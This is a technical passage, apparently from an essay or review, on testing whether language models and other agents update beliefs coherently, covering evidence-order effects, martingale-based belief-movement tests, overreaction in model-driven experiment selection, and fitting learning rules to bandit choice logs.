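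$$E_g\,KL(b\,\|\,q_g)=KL(b\,\|\,\bar q)+J,\qquad J=\sum_y b(y)\Big[\log\bar q(y)-E_g\log q_g(y)\Big]$$

The left side is the expected regret from reading the evidence in one random order. The first term on the right is the regret of the averaged forecast, and J is the gain from averaging. J is never negative, because the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. J is zero only if every order leads to the same forecast for the outcomes with nonzero probability under the reference.

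The halfway learner shows how much of the regret can come from the order of the evidence. After two successes and one failure, in any order, a Bayesian with a uniform prior gives a probability of 3/5 that the next trial will succeed.

| Order | Halfway learner's forecast | Regret (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Success, success, failure | 7/16 | 0.077 |
| Success, failure, success | 11/16 | 0.025 |
| Failure, success, success | 13/16 | 0.175 |

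The average regret is 0.0920 bits. The average forecast is 31/48, or about 65%, and its regret is 0.0065 bits. Averaging the forecasts therefore reduces regret by 0.0855 bits, or 93%.

Regret depends on which reference is used, so it does not measure coherence by itself. Only J concerns the order of the evidence. For example, an agent that is certain of a 90% success rate is perfectly coherent and always has J = 0, but its regret against the same Bayesian is 0.45 bits, almost five times the halfway learner's.

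### How large the order effects are

Chlon and colleagues tested two versions of Qwen2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters. The models read 256 random symbols and forecast the next one. With two possible symbols, the regret against a standard Bayesian was 0.020 bits for the smaller model and 0.011 for the larger. With four symbols it was 0.039 and 0.022. (The researchers first mixed in a 1% share of uniform guessing, so that no forecast could be zero.)

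Low regret after 256 symbols is weak evidence of Bayesian learning, since predicting from the observed frequencies would also do well by then. After four symbols the two methods differ sharply, because observed frequencies assign zero probability to any symbol that hasn't appeared. With four possible symbols, the smaller Qwen model's forecasts were 0.76 bits closer to the Bayesian forecasts than to the observed frequencies. However, this comparison used forecasts averaged over different orders of the symbols, so it doesn't show what the model predicts in a single run.

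The models appear to keep a summary of the data that does not depend on its order. The researchers could read the number of successes and trials almost perfectly from Qwen2.5-7B's internal activity. When they copied the relevant part of this activity from one prompt into another with different counts, the second prompt's forecast moved about 85% to 88% of the way to the first prompt's. Order effects therefore seem to disturb a calculation that is otherwise based on counts.

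Much of the order effect comes from positional encoding, the signal that marks where each word stands in the text. Chlon and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B sets of 16 examples in 16 different orders. The standard deviation of its forecasts across orders was about 7 percentage points. They then restarted the position count at each example, which kept the signal for word order within examples but removed the direct signal of which example came first. The standard deviation fell to about 1.6 points. Log loss rose slightly, from 0.89 to 0.92 bits, so removing most of the order effect did not improve the forecasts.

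They repeated this on a task in which the first example has a special meaning, and restarting the count raised log loss from 0.18 to 0.95 bits. The count is essential when order carries information, even though it disturbs forecasts from unordered data.

The researchers also trained small models from scratch on random yes-or-no sequences. Without positional encoding, order had no effect on the forecasts beyond rounding error. With any of four common encodings, reordering changed the forecasts slightly, with a standard deviation of 0.01 to 0.1 percentage points, far below Qwen's 7. Positional encoding makes order effects possible, but their size probably depends on the model's training, and Qwen was trained on ordinary text, where order usually matters.

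In these small models, the averaged regret over 200 outcomes was about 0.002 bits per outcome, and the regret for the worst order was 0.005 to 0.010 bits. Chlon and colleagues treat the difference as the gain from averaging, but J is defined by the average order, not the worst one. Their ranges also cover all five kinds of model, including the one without positional encoding. J is zero for that model, so its extra loss in the worst case must have another source. It may violate the swap condition, as the learner that counts only successes does.

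The benefit of averaging varies across more practical tasks. On 1,200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, averaging Qwen2.5-7B's forecasts over 16 orders of the worked examples reduced log loss by 0.003 bits compared with a typical single order. Accuracy stayed at about 70%. The averaged forecast got 359 questions wrong, and the model got 319 of those wrong in every order. On multiple-choice questions made from grade-school maths problems, averaging over eight orders reduced log loss by about 0.07 bits, again with almost no change in accuracy.

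In *Predictable Compression Failures*, Chlon, Karim and Awada (2026) reordered the evidence itself instead of worked examples. They took 3,059 questions, each with 3 to 60 passages of text, and presented the passages in 16 orders. Averaging the forecasts across orders gained 0.150 bits for a Qwen model and 0.014 for Llama 3.1 8B, a tenfold difference between models of similar size. The researchers scored each forecast against the answer the model preferred in the original order, whether or not it was right, so these gains do not measure improvement in accuracy. They shuffled passages only within six bands, which kept early passages fairly early, so a complete shuffle might have produced larger effects.

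The paper also reports that the spread of forecasts, measured as their average deviation from the mean forecast, grows with the logarithm of the number of passages. The published slope for Qwen is hard to reconcile with that definition. If the logarithm is natural, the slope implies that the average deviation rises by more than 1 between 3 and 60 passages, but for probabilities it can't exceed 0.5.

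### Whether averaging rescues a single run

An agent normally reads its history in one order and acts on the resulting forecast. Low average regret doesn't guarantee that this forecast is close to the one the agent would have made if it had read the same history in another order. Chlon and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no outcomes, the average squared difference between the forecasts after two random orders is at most twice the average regret, measured with natural logarithms. A regret of 0.020 bits, as for the smaller Qwen model, still allows a typical difference of up to 17 percentage points.

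Even the 7-point standard deviation measured with 16 examples is large enough to change decisions. If the forecasts are roughly normally distributed, two random orders differ by about 8 points on average. An agent might use these forecasts in the last round to choose between an arm and a lottery whose chance of winning is picked at random. It would then choose differently after the two orders about one time in twelve. The difference changes log loss only slightly, but it can reverse a choice if it moves the forecast across a threshold.

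A developer could build the averaging into the agent by having it read its history in many random orders and act on the mean forecast. Sixteen orders would cut the 7-point standard deviation to less than 2 points but take sixteen times as much compute. Averaging over every possible order would remove the variation, so the agent's beliefs would no longer depend on the order of its history.

An agent whose predictions are averaged over the possible orders of its evidence can still be incoherent. The averaged halfway learner gives the next success a probability of 3/4 after one success, 7/8 after two, and 1/2 after one success and one failure in either order. It therefore gives success-success-failure a probability of 1/2 × 3/4 × 1/8 = 3/64, and success-failure-success a probability of 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/2 = 4/64. An exchangeable prior would give both sequences the same probability. Averaging, like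 sorting the history, makes any agent pass the half of the symmetry test that compares beliefs after reordered histories, but it doesn't ensure that the agent gives the reordered histories themselves equal probabilities.

The reply by Chlon and colleagues therefore succeeds as a claim about forecasting. A model can predict nearly as well as a Bayesian without being one, and J measures how much of the shortfall comes from the order of the evidence. The reply does less to defend the coherence of an agent that acts on a single run, because the averaged forecast is not that agent's forecast unless something computes the average.

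### Models trained on data without an order

Order effects can be much smaller in models whose training data had no meaningful order. In *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning*, Zhu, Oermann and Cho (2026) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated problems. Each problem contained 20 example data sets, from which the model could infer a prior, and a new data set to predict. Each data point paired eight input numbers with an outcome.

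Zhu and colleagues tested order effects on yes-or-no outcomes by reordering the examples in each of 60 problems 10 times. They kept each outcome with its input, as a permuted history keeps each outcome with its action. They measured the difference between forecasts by the same divergence as above, but in natural-log units and averaged over both directions. The divergence between orders was 0.0002 when they reordered the data sets and 0.0001 when they reordered the data points within them. The model's divergence from the exact Bayesian forecast was 0.005. Order was a small part of the model's error, since for forecasts near 50% these divergences correspond to differences of about 1 percentage point between orders and 5 percentage points from the exact forecast.

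A designer can also build a model to ignore the order of its evidence. Using real temperature records, Zhu and colleagues compared their ordinary model with a version that ignores the order of the example data sets. When the training and test data came from the same mix of seasons, the ordinary model had a slightly better log loss, at −2.33 compared with −2.18. (Lower is better, and log loss can be negative for continuous quantities.) When they trained on the first half of the year and tested on the second, the ordinary model's loss rose to 7.13, compared with −0.20 for the order-free version. Forcing a model to ignore order can make its forecasts slightly worse in familiar conditions but much better in unfamiliar ones.

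In *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) studied 45 transformers with 4,051 parameters each. The models read groups of three symbols, in which one symbol stood for a cause and the other two for its effects. Swapping the first two symbols changed the forecasts for the third by no more than the models' ordinary forecasting error.

After reading two symbols, the network holds approximately the average of what each would have contributed alone, which explains the result because an average doesn't depend on order. The test is narrow because it swaps only two symbols and the training data had already presented every group in random order.

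Reordering the evidence should leave a model unaffected only when order is irrelevant, so a good test should include a case where the model ought to react to the change. Oh and Gobet (2026) included such a case in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, using models that predict people's choices in psychology experiments. They trained 14 models, with 135 million to 14 billion parameters, on 10.7 million human choices. Each model predicts a person's next choice from that person's earlier ones. Oh and Gobet put the earlier trials in 50 random orders and measured how much the prediction varied.

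In one experiment, 768 people picked the odd one out from sets of three objects. The sets were independent and people received no feedback, so the order should not matter, and reordering the sets barely changed the trained models' predictions. In the other, 1,295 people chose between smaller rewards soon and larger ones later, and each offer depended on the person's previous answer. Reordering these trials did change the predictions, as it should, because the experiment could never have generated the new sequence.

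The first result may have a simpler explanation, because a model that ignored a person's earlier choices would also give the same prediction after every order. Oh and Gobet show that their models rely heavily on what people saw and were told, but they checked this on other experiments, where the order of trials matters. A test of order is more convincing if it also shows that the prediction changes when the evidence itself changes.

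### From forecasts to choices

In all of these experiments, the model didn't choose what it observed. The tests on symbols involve one stream of outcomes, so they resemble a bandit problem with a single arm. The experiments with inputs are closer to a problem with several arms, since each input can serve as an arm, but the inputs were random or fixed in advance. These experiments therefore don't show whether a model that picks its own arms learns consistently across them.

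The full test on several arms takes fairly little computation if the experimenter can read the model's probabilities. The experimenter writes a history such as (A, click; A, click; A, no click; B, no click) and reads the probability the model gives to each outcome just before it appears. The experimenter then multiplies these probabilities, leaving out those of the words that name the arms, to get the probability of the history. This should be the same for all 12 orders of the four observations. With an open model, each order takes a single pass through the text.

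A model's next-word probabilities may still differ from the beliefs it acts on, especially if it reasons at length before it answers. The general-purpose language models in these studies are small or several years old, so the results are a poor guide to the size of order effects in today's leading models.

Choices can also make an order effect permanent. The halfway learner prefers a 60% lottery to headline A after success-success-failure, but prefers A after failure-success-success. If it always picks the option that looks better, then after the first order it takes the lottery in every later round, because it learns nothing new about A. After the second order, it shows A and keeps learning about it. If a forecaster received the same later data after either order, the difference between its forecasts would soon fade and would barely affect its log loss.

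## Tests based on how far and in which direction beliefs move

The symmetry test compares an agent's responses to the same evidence in different orders. An observer who has responses to only one order can instead track the agent's beliefs as the evidence arrives. If the agent is Bayesian, the direction of its next update should be unpredictable, and its beliefs should move a lot only if it is learning a lot.

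### How movement relates to uncertainty

Suppose the news program gives probability p to the claim H that headline A is better than headline B, and is about to receive a signal s. Bayes' rule gives it a new belief, P(H | s), for each signal it might receive. The average of these beliefs, weighted by the program's own probabilities for the signals, is

$$\sum_s P(s)\,P(H\mid s)=\sum_s P(H\text{ and }s)=P(H)=p$$

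This is the martingale property. A program that expected its belief to rise tomorrow would have reason to raise it today.

The claim has to stay the same from one round to the next. In the earlier example of a headline that switches between hot and cold, a Bayesian that has seen one click gives the next visitor a 60% chance of clicking and expects its forecast for the visitor after that to average 58%. The expected drop is coherent because the two forecasts concern different visitors. An observer can instead track a fixed claim, such as whether visitor 1,000 will click on A.

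Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, turn the martingale property into a test of how far beliefs move. They measure movement by the squared change in belief, and uncertainty by p(1−p), which is 0.25 at a belief of 50% and zero at certainty. If the belief moves from p to q, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

$$(q-p)^2-\big[p(1-p)-q(1-q)\big]=(2p-1)(p-q)$$

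A Bayesian's q averages to p, so the right side averages to zero. Expected movement therefore equals the expected fall in uncertainty, over one round or many. An observer can check this without knowing what signals the agent received. The result also holds in a bandit problem where the agent chooses the arms, because the average update is zero whichever arm it picks.

For example, suppose the program starts at 0.5 and receives a tip that names the better headline 75% of the time. Its belief moves to 0.75 or 0.25, so the movement is 0.25² = 0.0625 either way. Its uncertainty falls from 0.25 to 0.1875, also a change of 0.0625.

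This example can't reveal an error, because 2p−1 is zero when p is 0.5. Even a program that jumped to 0.99 after one tip would have a movement of 0.2401 and an equal fall in uncertainty. The test can reveal errors from the second tip onward. If the first tip favoured A, the program's belief in A is 0.75, and the next tip will favour A with probability 0.625. The belief then rises to 0.9 or falls back to 0.5. The average movement is 0.625 × 0.0225 + 0.375 × 0.0625 = 0.0375, and average uncertainty falls from 0.1875 to 0.15, also by 0.0375.

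Excess movement is the average amount by which movement exceeds the fall in uncertainty. It is positive when beliefs tend to return towards 50% and negative when they tend to move further away.

### Biases that raise or lower movement

In a 2019 draft of the paper, Augenblick and Rabin model four common biases by changing the weights in Bayes' rule:

$$\text{new odds}=(\text{old odds})^{\alpha}\times(\text{likelihood ratio})^{\beta}$$

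The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the signal is if H is true than if H is false. It is 3 for a tip in favour of A. A Bayesian has α = β = 1. The table shows an agent whose belief is correctly at 0.75 before the second tip, with one exponent set to 2 or ½.

| Agent | Belief after a tip for A | Belief after a tip for B | Average | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0 |
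| Overreaction (β = 2) | 0.96 | 0.25 | 0.70 | +0.027 |
| Underreaction (β = ½) | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.76 | −0.006 |
| Base-rate neglect (α = ½) | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.66 | +0.044 |
| Confirmation bias (α = 2) | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.88 | −0.067 |

The size of the effect varies widely between biases. Augenblick and Rabin simulated agents that started at 50%, received 20 such tips and then learned the truth. Agents with β = 1.25 moved 27% more than their fall in uncertainty justified. Agents with α = 0.75 moved 144% more, because they kept forgetting what they had learned and so kept changing their minds. Confirmation bias with α = 1.25 reduced movement by only 10%.

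An observer needs many runs to detect milder biases. With 100 simulated runs of 100 tips each, the test detected agents with β = 1.2 in 62% of cases. A standard test for correlation between successive updates detected them in 14%.

A single run can still be enough to reject an agent whose beliefs swing wildly. A coherent agent that starts at 50% has an expected total movement of at most 0.25, so its total will exceed 5 in at most one run in twenty. Augenblick and Rabin lower this limit to about 2.07. Six swings between 0.2 and 0.8 would exceed that, since each adds 0.36 (0.6 squared).

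Very little movement in a single run is never suspicious. For example, someone who gives a politician a 50% chance of getting through a campaign without a gaffe will grow slightly more confident each day that passes without one, and the squares of these many small changes add up to almost nothing. An agent that ignores its evidence also passes the test, because its beliefs never move.

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 593,218 forecasts of world events by 3,408 people and found that their beliefs moved 20% too much. They also tested an algorithm that estimates baseball teams' chances of winning, whose estimates moved about 7% too little over 11,753 games. Because the algorithm looks up how often teams have won from similar positions, its estimates can be accurate on average, with teams winning 70% of the games in which it gives them a 70% chance, even though its successive estimates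 are inconsistent with each other.

### How noise imitates overreaction

Readings of an agent's beliefs usually contain some error. Suppose each reading has an independent error with standard deviation σ. The change between two readings contains both errors, which add 2σ² to the average squared change. The errors also lower average measured uncertainty by σ² both before and after the update, so the average measured reduction in uncertainty stays the same. A perfect Bayesian therefore appears to have excess movement of 2σ² per step.

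If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, it adds 0.02 to the movement at each step, about a third of the 0.0625 that the first tip produces. Over ten steps it adds 0.2, nearly as much as the total movement expected from a Bayesian that starts at 50% and ends up certain.

Augenblick and Rabin think that noise is a minor problem in their data on human forecasters. To explain the excess movement, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 0.13 for beliefs near 50%, which they consider implausible. They also point out that random fluctuation in a person's actual beliefs is a real departure from Bayesian updating.

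A language model's answers can vary from one run to the next because of measurement error or unstable beliefs. An experimenter can separate the two by reading each belief twice from the same written reasoning. Any difference between the two readings is measurement error. If the readings agree but the model reaches different conclusions each time it reasons about the same evidence, its beliefs are unstable.

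### Entrenchment while a model reasons

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, test the direction of updates instead of their size. They collect many pairs of earlier and later beliefs and fit a straight line:

$$b_{\text{later}}-b_{\text{earlier}}=\beta_0+M\,b_{\text{earlier}}+\text{error}$$

The slope M is the Martingale Score. For a Bayesian it should be zero, because the earlier belief shouldn't predict the update. With a slope of 0.1, the average change in belief is six percentage points higher for a model that starts at 80% than for one that starts at 20%. He et al. call a positive slope entrenchment, because the model tends to move further in the direction it already favoured. A negative slope indicates overreaction.

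The study tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, all of which are now old. The models forecast real events, judged contested opinions from the online forum r/ChangeMyView, and predicted whether a machine-learning conference would accept a paper. They either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves. GPT-4o also served as the judge, reading the reasoning and assigning a probability after each step.

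The slope was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, task and prompt that used step-by-step reasoning. It averaged 0.037 per step for forecasts, 0.103 for contested opinions and 0.086 for conference papers. Telling models to question their own views hardly changed the slope. Debate gave less consistent results. On forecasts, 12 of its 18 slopes were negative, though none was statistically significant.

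For forecasts, steeper slopes went with less accurate probabilities. This makes the score useful as a warning sign, although it doesn't measure accuracy itself.

The models in this experiment received no new outside evidence as they reasoned. An ideal Bayesian would have worked out every consequence of its information at the start, so its beliefs wouldn't move. Real reasoners discover things by thinking, and the slope shows whether they mostly discover reasons to believe what they already believed.

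Independent noise can't explain the positive slopes. An error that makes the earlier reading too high also makes the update look too low, which pushes the slope down. For a Bayesian whose true beliefs have variance V across questions, the measured slope is

$$-\frac{\sigma^2}{V+\sigma^2}$$

If the true beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, the slope is −0.2. Correcting for this noise would make the entrenchment that He and colleagues found look stronger.

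Their judge might have introduced a different error, because it filled in the beliefs for all the steps at once. Its instructions were to consider only the reasoning up to each step, but it could see the later steps. Suppose the true starting beliefs have variance 0.04, and the reasoning adds unpredictable changes with variance 0.02. If the judge places its first estimate a tenth of the way from the true starting belief to the final one, it creates a slope of about +0.045. He and colleagues found that other models and two human evaluators largely agreed with the judge, but the human evaluators did the same task, so this agreement doesn't rule out hindsight.

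### Overreaction between rounds of experiments

In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied models that choose what evidence to collect. Their tasks resemble bandit problems with hundreds or thousands of arms. In each round, a model proposed a batch of experiments, such as reactions with particular combinations of ingredients, and saw only the results of those experiments. The researchers looked up the results in existing datasets instead of running new experiments.

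The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7. The seven datasets included proteins, chemical reactions, solar-cell materials and metal catalysts, with between 301 and 159,129 possible experiments. Each run lasted ten rounds of three to ten experiments, and the researchers repeated each condition 15 times.

They used three prompts to vary how much knowledge from training the models could use. The first gave the real chemical names and properties. The second replaced the names with labels such as "ligand 1" but kept the properties for most datasets. The third removed all the chemistry and asked the models to optimise an unknown function of options with names like "birch" and "bird".

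The researchers measured beliefs in two ways. A judge model, GPT-5-mini, read the reasoning from each round and gave each ingredient a probability of belonging to the best combination. The researchers also inferred beliefs from the proposed batches. If a batch has b experiments and there are n choices for an ingredient, a choice that appears k times gets a probability of

$$\frac{k+1}{n+b}$$

With four possible bases and a batch of five, a base that appears in every experiment gets 6/9, or 67%, and each of the others gets 11%. The two measures had a correlation of 0.76 across 13,484 pieces of reasoning. Both covered six datasets, because neither suited the metal mixtures in the seventh. They also treated each ingredient separately, so they missed views such as "this base works only with that solvent".

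To correct the Martingale Score for noise, Akke and colleagues replaced the current reading with the one from one round before the update began. The earlier reading's error is unrelated to the errors in the update, so it doesn't bias the slope.

Their correction for excess movement estimates the noise from successive changes in belief. An error that makes one reading too high makes the change before it look too large and the change after it too small. For a Bayesian, the product of the two changes therefore averages −σ², and multiplying this average by −2 gives the 2σ² that the researchers need to subtract.

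Both corrections were tested on a simulated Bayesian with noise added to its beliefs. Without them, the slope was −0.035 and the excess movement was 0.024, so the agent looked overreactive. The corrections brought both values close to zero.

The language models still overreacted after these corrections. Excess movement was positive and the slope was negative under all three prompts and at every step. The first update was about three times as large as later ones. Beliefs inferred from the batches gave the same result.

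The correction for movement probably makes this finding more conservative, because it would also remove some real overreaction. A model that overreacted to one result and reversed itself in the next round would produce the same pattern as noise.

But neither correction deals with a judge that consistently reports probabilities that are too extreme. Suppose a coherent agent is at 0.75, and the next tip will take it to 0.9 or 0.5, as in the earlier example. If the judge squares the odds, it reports 0.9 followed by 0.99 or 0.5. The agent then appears to have excess movement of 0.076, although its beliefs are coherent. Akke and colleagues found that the judge's probabilities were overconfident when compared with the true results, but could not determine how much of the overconfidence came from the judge and how much from the models.

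An average can also hide entrenchment in particular beliefs. On one reaction, GPT-5.4 chose the best ligand (a molecule that binds to the metal catalyst) in 5.6% of its selections when it saw the real names, compared with 48.5% when the names were meaningless. With the real names, it usually chose a much better-known ligand. A belief that starts near zero and stays there adds almost nothing to movement, so the model can neglect a good option because of its prior and still look overreactive overall. This neglect may be coherent, because a Bayesian with a strong enough prior would do the same.

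The models' choices stayed close to experiments already in the prompt. They mentioned exploring in 92% of their reasoning, but a stronger stated intention to explore didn't lead to more novel choices. They explored more when the researchers removed past results from the prompt and let them learn only through a statistical tool. Akke and colleagues think relying on the results in the prompt also causes the overreaction. But they measured beliefs only in models without the tool, so their data don't show whether removing the results would also make beliefs move less. None of the set-ups clearly outperformed the average of the statistical methods across the datasets.

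### Whether batch frequencies are beliefs

The frequencies in a batch would be good estimates of belief if the models used Thompson sampling, a bandit strategy. An agent using it draws one possible state of the world at random, weighted by its beliefs, and picks the best option in that state. The probability that it chooses an option therefore equals the probability it assigns to that option being best.

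Other strategies break this link. Suppose an agent choosing between two bases always runs all five experiments in a batch on the one it considers more likely to be best. If its belief in the first base falls from 55% to 45%, it switches all five experiments. The estimate from the formula above then falls from 86% to 14%, a drop of 71 percentage points after a ten-point change in belief. A coherent agent would seem to overreact far too much, and the noise corrections wouldn't help, because the error depends on the agent's strategy.

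The formula can also hide large changes. With 20 possible amino acids and a batch of ten, a model that is certain about one and uses it in every experiment scores only 37%. An agent may also include an option to reduce its uncertainty about that option, so the choice is weak evidence that the agent thinks it is likely to be best.

These frequencies are better described as summaries of choices than as beliefs. The switch points described earlier can more reasonably be called beliefs, because the experimenter designs the payoffs so that only belief affects the choice. The correlation of 0.76 shows that the models mostly did what their reasoning suggested. But the judge could often see the final selections in the reasoning, and a sentence such as "let's try this base next" may express a plan instead of a belief.

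A model's stated beliefs may also differ from its internal ones. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compared the two during repeated interactions and found that internal beliefs updated in a much more Bayesian way than stated beliefs in the early rounds. Updating became less Bayesian as the interactions went on. A model's written reasoning might therefore overstate how much its internal beliefs overreact.

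### Why one study found entrenchment and the other overreaction

The two studies' results most likely differ because the studies gave the models different kinds of evidence. He et al. measured how beliefs changed as a model thought about information it already had, while Akke et al. measured how they changed between rounds of new results. The same model could easily become more confident in its favoured hypothesis while thinking, then abandon it too quickly when the next result arrived.

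Akke and colleagues offer a similar explanation. They note that earlier studies found entrenchment where models had rich prior knowledge but no new data, and overreaction where they had no useful knowledge and only weak data. Their own experiments combined rich knowledge with weak data, and the net effect was overreaction.

People also overreact to weak evidence. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2023), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, gave 500 people signals of 16 different strengths about which of two states was true. They reacted too much to signals that were right less than 60% of the time, and too little to those that were right more than two-thirds of the time. They treated some very weak signals as twice as strong as they were. A few noisy measurements from a space of 159,129 proteins are also weak evidence about which protein is best.

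Differences in measurement may have contributed to the disagreement. Akke and colleagues' judge read one round at a time, so it had less opportunity for hindsight. They also used newer models and questions with many possible answers instead of two. The earlier study's lack of a noise correction doesn't explain the disagreement, because adding one would move the two results further apart.

### Coherent agents with a wrong model

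The main objection to all these tests is that a coherent agent can fail them if its model of the data-generating process is wrong. The martingale property holds under the agent's own probabilities for the signals, but a test on real data depends on how often the signals actually occur, which may differ from those probabilities.

The overreacting agent in the table squares the likelihood ratio, so a tip for A multiplies its odds of A by nine instead of three. A Bayesian who believes that tips are right 90% of the time would make the same updates. If tips are actually right 75% of the time, the observer will find the same excess movement of 0.027 in both agents, even though the Bayesian is coherent and is wrong only about how accurate the tips are.

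A wrong prior has a similar effect. Suppose the two headlines are equally likely to be better, but a Bayesian program starts out 90% sure of A. It knows how reliable the tips are, so its belief rises to 96% or falls to 75%. These outcomes are equally likely, so its belief falls to 86% on average. An observer would call this overreaction, but the program is correcting its initial error. The effect can be small if the prior is only slightly wrong. In simulations by Augenblick and Rabin, the test hardly ever detected agents that started at 60% instead of 50%.

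The halfway learner is a more extreme case. Its predictions have the martingale property by its own probabilities, so its forecast for the next visitor is also its forecast for visitor 1,000. It expects this forecast to settle at 0 or 1. But if the chance of a click is always 50%, the forecast never settles, and its average total movement passes the limit of 2.07 after 26 visitors.

Molavi's theorem on hidden signals implies that an observer who allows any beliefs about the signals can explain almost any series of updates as coherent. Akke and colleagues argue that testing for the martingale property compares a series of beliefs with itself, without reference to the best possible strategy. This is true only if the agent's expectations about the data match the real frequencies. Their models may have overestimated how informative individual measurements were, in which case overreaction could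 reflect a mistaken view of chemistry.

An experimenter who controls how the signals are generated can partly answer the objection by telling the agent the true prior odds and the reliability of the signals, as in the bingo-cage task, and comparing its beliefs with the correct posteriors. Augenblick and colleagues did this in their laboratory experiment. They measured excess movement in sports betting and financial markets, where they didn't know how the signals arose. But even in the laboratory, a person who misjudges the strength of a signal could be applying Bayes' rule correctly to that mistaken estimate.

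A stronger answer is to use switch points to measure the agent's probability that the next tip will favour A. The experimenter then shows a tip for A to one copy of the agent and a tip for B to another, and averages the two resulting beliefs, weighted by the agent's probabilities for each tip. The average should equal the belief before the tip. An agent with a belief of 0.75 that thinks tips are right 90% of the time expects the next one to favour A with probability 0.7. Its belief becomes 0.964 after a tip for A and 0.25 after a tip for B, so its average is 0.7 × 0.964 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.75 and it passes. An agent that starts at the same belief and knows tips are right 75% of the time, but overreacts to them, gets an average of 0.70 and fails.

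Experimenters can also let a model generate its own data, as Falck and colleagues did with continuations and Kim and colleagues did with repeated answers. The model's expectations are then correct by construction, but the test no longer shows how the model responds to outside evidence.

Akke and colleagues' tasks would allow the stronger method. Before revealing each result, a researcher could ask the model how likely it thinks a high or a low yield is. The researcher could then show invented high and low yields to separate copies of the model and check whether the two updates cancel out when weighted by the model's own probabilities. If they did, the overreaction would come from what the model expects of the experiments, and its updating would satisfy the martingale property.

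## Language models and trained agents in bandit tasks

When an agent chooses its own arms, researchers usually study its learning by fitting models to its choices. They specify a few learning rules, calculate how probable each rule makes the agent's actual choices, and see which fits best. An ordinary log is enough, with no restarts or written histories. But this method tests only the learning rules that the researchers specify, whereas the symmetry test covers every exchangeable model.

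### Fitting learning models to a log

*On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (Ostwald, Bruckner and colleagues, 2026) fully specifies a Bayesian bandit learner. In its task, the chances of success on two buttons always add up to 1. In the news program's case, the click rates of headlines A and B would add up to 100%, so a click on A and no click on B would be equally good evidence for A. Because both headlines would be equally informative, exploring would have no benefit, and the best plan would be to show whichever headline looks better.

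The Bayesian learner starts with a uniform prior over A's click rate, so it prefers A whenever more outcomes have favoured A than B. In the model, the agent takes the option the learner prefers with probability 1−τ and mistakenly takes the other with probability τ. Multiplying the probabilities of the individual choices gives the probability of all the choices in the log.

A rival model is the fixed-step learner, which psychologists call the Rescorla–Wagner model. It keeps an estimate m of A's click rate and moves it a fixed fraction λ of the way towards each new outcome x, which is 1 if the outcome favours A and 0 if it favours B:

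$$m_{\text{new}}=m+\lambda\,(x-m)$$

This is the halfway learner when λ = 1/2. The Bayesian's estimate follows the same formula, but its step is 1/3 for the first outcome, then 1/4, 1/5 and so on. The shrinking step gives every outcome equal weight, so their order doesn't matter.

A third candidate is win-stay-lose-shift, which *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) defines as a choice rule. The agent repeats its last arm after a success and switches to a random other arm after a failure. With two arms whose success rates add up to 1, this is the same as a fixed-step learner with λ = 1.

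A short log may not distinguish these models. Suppose the program makes the following six choices:

| Choice | Bayesian prefers | Halfway learner prefers | Program shows | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No preference | No preference | A | Click |
| 2 | A | A | A | Click |
| 3 | A | A | A | No click |
| 4 | A | B | A | Click |
| 5 | A | A | A | No click |
| 6 | A | B | B | Click |

Each model predicts four of the last five choices correctly. Both fit best with τ = 0.2, and both then give those five choices a probability of 0.8⁴ × 0.2, or about 0.08. (A coin-tosser gives them 0.03.)

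More data would normally distinguish the Bayesian from the halfway learner, but no amount of data from this task could distinguish the halfway learner from win-stay-lose-shift. This is because the halfway learner's estimate is always above 1/2 after an outcome that favours A and below 1/2 after one that favours B. The same is true of every fixed-step learner with λ of at least 1/2.

Researchers can find such problems by simulating agents whose learning rule they know and checking whether the fitting procedure identifies it. Ostwald and colleagues did this with simulated groups of 60 participants, each making 300 choices. The procedure reliably identified the Bayesian learner when τ was below 0.4. With more slips, it selected a model of pure guessing. Its estimates of λ were good when the true value was between 0.1 and 0.3, but hardly changed with the true value above 0.5, as expected if those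 learners all make the same choices.

They then fitted the models to the choices of 60 people. The Bayesian learner was the best model for 44 of them and the fixed-step learner for 16. The comparison penalised the fixed-step learner for its extra parameter, so it ranked first only if it gave a person's 300 choices more than about 17 times the probability that the Bayesian learner gave them.

### What a poor fit rules out

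The Bayesian learner in this comparison has a uniform prior, knows that the two success rates add up to 1 and slips at a constant rate. An agent could be coherent and still fit this learner badly. Suppose the news program starts with a Beta(8, 2) prior for A's click rate, and so expects a rate of 80%. After three outcomes in a row that favour B, it still expects 8/13, or 62%, and keeps showing A. The learner with the uniform prior would have switched to B after the first outcome. The program still passes the symmetry test, because the order of the outcomes never affects its beliefs.

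*Boundedly Rational Meta-Learning in Sequential Consumer Choice* (Khosravi, Kleiman-Weiner and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compares several learners that differ in their priors. People chose repeatedly among three fictitious airlines on a series of routes, and saw whether each flight was on time. One model is a Bayesian that plans optimally on each route but starts afresh on the next. Another carries everything it has learned about each airline from route to route. A third carries over only a single random draw from its beliefs about the airlines.

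The third model fitted best. The first model's poor fit shows only that people don't treat routes as unrelated. They could still be Bayesians who think an airline's performance on one route is informative about another. The second model's failure is more interesting, but that model assumes a Bayesian who also plans ahead perfectly, apart from random slips. Khosravi and colleagues found the same pattern with other priors, shorter planning horizons and a different choice rule, but they could try only a limited number of combinations.

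The symmetry test needs no such list. But when an agent fails the test, a fitted model can describe how the agent behaves instead, such as how fast it forgets.

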